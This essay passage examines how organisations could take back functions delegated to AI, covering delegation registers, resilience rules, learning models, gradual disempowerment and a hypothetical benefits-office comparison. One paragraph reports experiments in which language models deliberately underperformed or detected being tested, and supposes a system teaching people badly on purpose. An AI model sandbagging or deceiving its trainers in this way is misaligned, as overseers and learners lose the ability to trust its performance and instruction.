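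*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, treats delegation as reversible. Each team keeps a register of what it has delegated, how much autonomy the AI has, why, and how well the AI has performed. The AI gains autonomy only after three, five or eight work cycles of good results, depending on the level, but any team member can reduce its autonomy immediately and without approval. For work that the AI does with substantial autonomy, the team also schedules periods when people do it alone.

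The human-only periods are the most useful part for reversion. Without them, a team could take a task away from the AI in an afternoon and find that nobody was ready to do it. Heydari argues more generally that organisations can change who does a task faster than they can restore the skill it needs. An agency could see from the register which functions it had handed over, which many organisations probably couldn't list today. But the register records how well the AI does the job, not how, so it would be of little help to people trying to take over the AI's method.

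Shelby would have financial firms classify each AI system by what would happen if they lost it. A system is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or provider, *degradable* if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and *irreducible* if there is no fallback. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate, even if its documents still list the fallback. For example, a bank might count on its call centre to take over from a chatbot, then gradually cut the centre's staff until it could no longer do so.

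Financial regulators already require something similar. British firms must set a limit on tolerable disruption to each important service and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. The European Union has applied comparable rules since January 2025. Both sets of rules cover AI. However, a bank could presumably comply by switching to another company's model, which would keep the service going even if nobody could run it. The new model might also lack procedures that the old one had developed.

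Outside finance, the requirements are looser. The EU AI Act lists redundancy as one way to make a high-risk system robust, and says this "may" include backup plans. *The Law of Stop* would go further by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services running when AI fails, including by keeping offline copies of essential records and testing whether staff can restore them. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) observes that rules on human oversight require a person to be present but set no standard for that person's competence. It recommends that operators in defence and aerospace take regular turns working without AI, and that their unaided performance count as a measure of readiness alongside the state of the equipment.

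Nobody knows how much unaided work would be enough. Bauer's model puts the minimum share of cases that people must work through themselves at

$$h_{\min}=\frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi+\gamma}$$

where $\pi$ is how often the AI fails, and $\varphi$ and $\gamma$ reflect how quickly people learn and forget. With Bauer's figures, software developers would have to work through 75 percent of cases if the AI failed 30 percent of the time, and radiologists 92 percent if it failed 10 percent of the time. The better the AI, the more work people would have to do to stay ready for its failures, until there was hardly any point in having it.

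That conclusion depends on Bauer's assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The accountants at AccComp seem to have relearned their work largely through routine calculations, so the real share may be much lower. The share would also depend on whether practice on old or simulated cases works as well as practice on live ones.

These proposals remain largely untested. Bara leaves field trials to future work, Shelby's examples are illustrations, and Bauer's percentages come from a model. There doesn't seem to be a published trial in which an organisation adopted such a scheme, ran an AI system for years and then took the function back.

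A stricter rule would make organisations prove, before they deploy an AI system, that their staff can run the service without it for a set time, such as 72 hours. This would achieve little on its own, because the staff would have been doing the job the week before and would pass easily. The test would have to be repeated every year or so, with whoever was then on duty, at the current workload and with the connected systems running as usual. It would also have to last long enough for postponed work to start causing trouble.

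### What a drill can say about the new method

Suppose the river agency runs such a drill each spring, and its operators keep a simulated river within the old flood limits. The agency then has good evidence that it could go back to the older method, at least for a few days. It has learned almost nothing about whether its operators could carry out the AI system's procedure, because they never tried it. A run of successful drills might even do harm if managers decided they no longer needed to keep the system's notes and logs.

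The drills could still help with a takeover indirectly. Operators who regularly set the gates, like claims staff who know the farms, would be more likely to understand the system's choices. The agency could also run the AI system on the same simulated storms and compare the damage. If most of the difference came from one kind of storm at one dam, the agency could limit the takeover to that case and test its operators on it separately.

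## Whether taking over is harder than rebuilding

An agency that drills its operators every spring still wants people who can run the river and pays for them. The most pessimistic writers on delegation to AI doubt that this will last. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment, the slow transfer of work and decisions to AI across society, could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. If they are right, it may hardly matter whether taking over is harder than rebuilding, because nobody will be able to try either.

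### Why people might never get a function back

Most of the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give concern incentives. Companies that insist on human oversight lose ground to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Training an expert takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop preparing for a job, and firms stop teaching it, once they expect AI to do it, so the skill can start to disappear before AI has replaced anyone.

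A remedy in one part of society can also cause trouble in another. If AI did most paid work, a government might tax the profits and share them out. But it would then depend less on taxes from its citizens and have less reason to listen to those citizens. Officials who tried to review the AI systems' work might find that they needed more AI to do the review.

Kulveit and colleagues present all this as a risk that people can still reduce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts such a loss as permanent only if people have no realistic means of ever restoring their influence. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets that test. An agency that tried once to take back its flood gates and failed would also fall far short of meeting it.

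"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't distinguish between skills that people have lost and practices that people never had. Some of its examples are closer to the second, such as markets too fast for people to take part in and laws too complex to follow without AI. The distinction may not matter much for a general warning about human influence, but it matters to anyone who wants a particular function back. One of the paper's proposals, requiring that people be able to understand what AI systems produce, would help with both problems.

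Later writers have mostly focused on lost skill. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes institutions that keep moving money and experts from long-term work to the latest crisis. Once expertise falls below some level, rebuilding it would have to compete for money with AI systems that already do the job, and a rational institution would not pay for it. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach that point in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. The simulations illustrate a mechanism and are weak evidence about real timelines.

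Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, give a more specific reason, which is that people need some skill in order to acquire more. In their model, $H$ is human capability, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD$$

The first term is learning and the second is forgetting, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their speeds. Park and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 so that people can learn a little even when they start with nothing. Since learning is very slow when $H$ is close to zero, they conclude that taking the AI away would not restore a lost skill within any period that institutions plan for.

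Their equation doesn't seem to support so strong a conclusion. If people stop delegating altogether, a workforce with no skill takes about $4.6/\alpha$ to reach half of full capability, and one that still has a quarter of full capability takes about $1.1/\alpha$. Park and colleagues put the timescale at $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$, which would be right only if learning never sped up from its slow start. On their assumptions, losing everything makes recovery roughly four times slower than losing three-quarters. Recovery from nothing could still take decades if $\alpha$ is small.

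They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, from a period when internet use was spreading. Such data can't show what happens when a technology goes away. The accountants in the study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did lose their software, and they relearned at least part of the work, though they had not forgotten everything.

The model does not represent AI-originated practices separately. People would start at $H=0$, as if they had once had the skill and lost all of it.

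*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) comes closer to the distinction. It separates a shortage of human judgement from routines that an AI system shaped and staff still follow, both of which can remain after an organisation withdraws the system. But staff can carry out those routines, so they are not practices that only the machine held. Other critics of the gradual disempowerment argument have asked whether institutions were healthy before AI, or whether a loss of relative power would leave people worse off, but neither question depends on who ever held the practice.

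Losing influence and being unable to do the work are also different problems. Yao compares delegation to AI with representative democracy, in which citizens leave lawmaking to others but can still understand, criticise and replace them. By analogy, society needs some people who can build AI systems, others who can interpret and challenge them, and institutions that can revise them. It could perhaps have all of these even if nobody could do an AI system's job by hand. A perfect manual for the job, meanwhile, would not help if nobody would pay people to use it.

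### A comparison in months

If somebody does want the function back and will pay, the time that rebuilding and takeover need can be broken into stages. The following breakdown is a simplification for the sake of comparison, not an established model:

$$\text{rebuilding time}=\text{rediscovery}+\text{course-writing}+\text{staffing}$$

$$\text{takeover time}=\text{extraction}+\text{checking}+\text{course-writing}+\text{staffing}$$

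Rediscovery means getting the old method to work again, including any testing needed. Extraction means writing down the AI system's procedure, and checking means testing the result against the system and on people. Staffing covers both hiring and training. If people cannot perform the practice at all, they cannot take it over, and the sum is meaningless.

A hypothetical benefits office gave its claims to an AI system ten years ago, and nobody has used the old method since. All the figures here are invented and given in months.

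| Stage | Rebuild the old method | Take over, AI system available | Take over, AI system gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery or extraction | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Checking | Included above | 6 | 6 |
| Course-writing | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Staffing | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 33 | 36 | 54 |

Extraction is quicker than rediscovery while the system is available, because staff can ask it to decide any claim they like. Without it, they would have to work backwards from old decisions. But writing the course takes longer for a takeover than for rebuilding, because there is no old syllabus to start from.

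Treating the staffing times as equal makes takeover look faster than it would be. The office now receives 100,000 claims a week, up from 40,000 before automation. A worker using the old method can decide 125 claims a week, so the office would need 800 workers, compared with 320 before. The AI system compares each claim with thousands of others, and a worker who does this by hand can decide only 25 a week, so the office would need 4,000 workers. If it can hire and train 800 people in 18 months, 4,000 would take 90 months at the same rate, and the whole takeover would take nine years.

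### What would reverse the ranking

With equal staffing times and the AI system available, rebuilding is only three months faster, so a modest change in one estimate would make takeover faster. If the law had changed so much that rediscovery took 24 months, rebuilding would take 45 months. If the system had kept clear notes and extraction took two months, takeover would take 32 months. But once the system is gone, takeover would be faster only if rediscovery took more than 33 months. If a few staff had kept using the old method, the office could return to it and skip most of the rediscovery.

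Staffing can change the order too. If the AI system had found a better way to sort claims, and people could use it too, a worker could decide 250 a week. The office would then need only 400 workers. Hiring and training them at the same rate would take nine months, and the takeover would be complete in 27 months. The number of claims a person can decide each week therefore matters more than most of the other estimates.

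The office could also mix the methods. If it used the slow AI procedure for the most difficult tenth of claims and the old method for the rest, it would need 400 workers for the first group and 720 for the second, or 1,120 in all. That is much closer to the 800 needed for the old method alone than to the 4,000 needed for the AI procedure alone.

These totals assume that the attempt succeeds. Suppose that, with the AI system available, there is an even chance that people cannot follow the procedure, and that the office learns this only when checking ends, after 12 months. If it then starts rebuilding, it finishes after 45 months. An office that tries takeover first would therefore take 40.5 months on average. It could avoid the delay by working on both at once, but it would have to pay for two teams.

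Rebuilding and takeover may not deliver the same service, either. Rebuilding the old method brings back the old rate of wrong payments. To compare the two fairly, the office would also have to count the time its staff would need to bring the old method up to the AI system's standard, and nobody could estimate that with much confidence.

### Reasons to expect takeover to be harder

No retired caseworker has used the AI system's method, so none can look at a trainee's mistake and say which step she missed. This seems more likely to slow a takeover than to prevent it, since the first few people to learn the method can train others.

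A more serious problem is that nobody has shown that people can do the work. If an office is rebuilding a practice that people once held and its trainees are still failing after a year, it has some reason to blame the course, because earlier staff learned the job. In a takeover, the office can't easily tell a bad course from an impossible task, so it doesn't know when to give up.

It would help to run a small trial in which the office gives ten good caseworkers the procedure and as much time as they want. If they reach the right decisions slowly, the barrier is speed or volume rather than understanding or memory, and the office can at least calculate how many people it would need. Offices that rebuild instead should probably run a trial too, because having once handled 40,000 claims with 320 people doesn't prove that 800 people can handle 100,000 under today's law.

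The AI system may also change its procedure while people are learning it. In the example, the office finishes extraction in month 6 and staffing in month 36. If the system revised a random 2 percent of its rules each month, about 45 percent of the extracted rules would have changed at least once in those 30 months ($1-0.98^{30}$). The office could teach from a frozen copy, but the copy would gradually suit current claims less well. Rebuilders have a similar problem, since their method stopped developing ten years ago.

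People may have good reason not to trust the system as a teacher. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests or detected that they were being tested. A system that deliberately taught badly would make its practice look harder to learn than it is. The paper also discusses "authority gradients", a term from aviation for large gaps in experience or rank that discourage people from speaking up. The expert may also overestimate what the learner knows. Both problems could plausibly arise when a caseworker studies with a system that has decided fifty million claims.

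Human teachers aren't always reliable, of course. A caseworker who teaches everything she knows makes herself easier to replace.

Even an honest system may have a procedure that people should not adopt. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority flagged childcare benefit claims for possible fraud using a self-learning system that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Frimpong recounts that a parliamentary inquiry found the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Staff who learned to reproduce the system's choices would have learned to discriminate. People therefore also have to check whether a procedure is lawful and fair, which could easily take longer than the six months in the example.

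### Reasons to expect it to be easier

An organisation can keep an AI system working long after it would have lost touch with a retired expert. In the benefits office, having the system available saves 18 months of extraction. Whether it is available may depend on the contract the office signed with the supplier ten years earlier. Frimpong proposes that organisations preserve a record of a system's decisions when they withdraw it. The record is mainly meant to hold people accountable for harm, but it would also help with a takeover.

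Records of an AI system's work can also cover far more cases than any person has seen. At 100,000 claims a week, the system decides 5.2 million a year. A caseworker who decides 125 a week for 48 weeks a year decides 6,000. If one claim in 100,000 is of a certain type, the caseworker would see one about every 17 years, while a year of the system's log would contain about 52. Trainees could practise on all of them, provided the log also recorded the information the system had at the time.

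The office may not need the whole practice. Perhaps two of the system's many comparisons prevent most of the wrong payments, and a caseworker can add both to the old method in a few extra minutes per claim. Somebody would still have to find out which two, and other steps might depend on one that looks unnecessary, as Fogbank depended on an impurity. People rebuilding a practice can also settle for a partial version, as a country might if it wants only a crude bomb. So this option favours takeover mainly when a few steps account for most of the AI system's advantage.

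Missing experts and out-of-date courses are less serious problems, because an office can plan for them by allowing more time. More time doesn't help if no person can perform the practice, or if it needs more workers than the office could ever hire. Keeping the AI system doesn't remove that danger, but it lets the office discover the problem after a small trial rather than after hiring thousands of people.

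### Using AI to recover what people forgot

AI could also speed up rebuilding by searching decades of case files, comparing editions of a manual and drafting exercises for trainees. If this halved the time the benefits office spent on rediscovery and course-writing, rebuilding would take 25.5 months instead of 33. If the same help halved the time for extraction, checking and course-writing, the takeover would take 27 months instead of 36. Staffing would then take up most of the time in both cases, because people would still have to practise. An office giving up AI out of distrust would also have to decide whether to accept this help.

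In October 2026 an AI system recovered knowledge that the people who once held it had forgotten. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) concerns ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. ECDSA relies on mathematical curves, and a US standard adopted in 2000 derived each of its curves from a starting number called a *seed*. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to produce curves with a secret weakness.

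According to *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026), two NSA engineers generated the seeds in the late 1990s, and years later nobody could remember exactly how. In the best-known story, Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, derived them from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, had forgotten the details, and a search for archives found nothing.

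An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model, Claude, without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The story about the joke was wrong. The NSA's program had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried its output, 20 bytes at a time, until a seed gave a usable curve. The seed for the P-256 curve was the 1,842nd the program tried after starting from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

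In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), the cryptography engineer Valsorda, who had announced a prize for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it by writing a new version of the program. The discovery means the NSA had far too little freedom in choosing seeds to create the kind of backdoor some critics had described.

The case is encouraging for people trying to rebuild a practice, but it also shows the risk of relying on former practitioners, because people following a half-remembered story can search in the wrong place for years. However, the engineers' method was a fact about what a program had done, and it was easier to recover than a skill for several reasons.

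The search was small, because two years contain about 63 million seconds and a computer can try them all. Nobody could list the ways in which a good caseworker might weigh a claim. The answer was also easy to verify, because the right clock reading exactly reproduces published numbers many digits long, which a wrong one would essentially never do by chance. At the benefits office, several reconstructions of the old method might each agree with 95 percent of the surviving decisions and still disagree about the next difficult claim.

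Finally, the search for how the NSA made the seeds had to succeed only once, because anybody can now read the answer for as long as the page exists. If one caseworker recovered the old method of deciding claims, the office would still have to teach it to 799 others, and then to their replacements.

Even the recovery of the seeds is incomplete. The reconstructed program finds about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda could not find the rule that excluded the rest. In the run that produced P-256, for instance, the 876th seed also passed every known test, but the agency never published it. People can judge whether the curves are safe without knowing this rule, but they would need it to choose the next seed exactly as the engineers would have. That second task is closer to what a rebuilt benefits office has to do every day.

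Nobody needed to recover the engineers' mathematical skill, either. Valsorda notes that the calculations for checking a curve were state of the art in 1997, but standard software now does them in minutes. At the benefits office, ordinary software might likewise be able to do some of what the old caseworkers learned over years, which would shorten training.

An AI system helping the office would have to reconstruct judgement from incomplete files, with no exact answer to check against. It might fill the gaps with steps of its own that fit the old decisions equally well. The staff would then learn a mixture of the old human method and a new AI-originated practice, perhaps without realising it. The mixture might work well, but the office could no longer assume that people had ever done the whole job that way. Retired caseworkers could identify the steps that nobody used to take, if the office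 asked them while they were still around.
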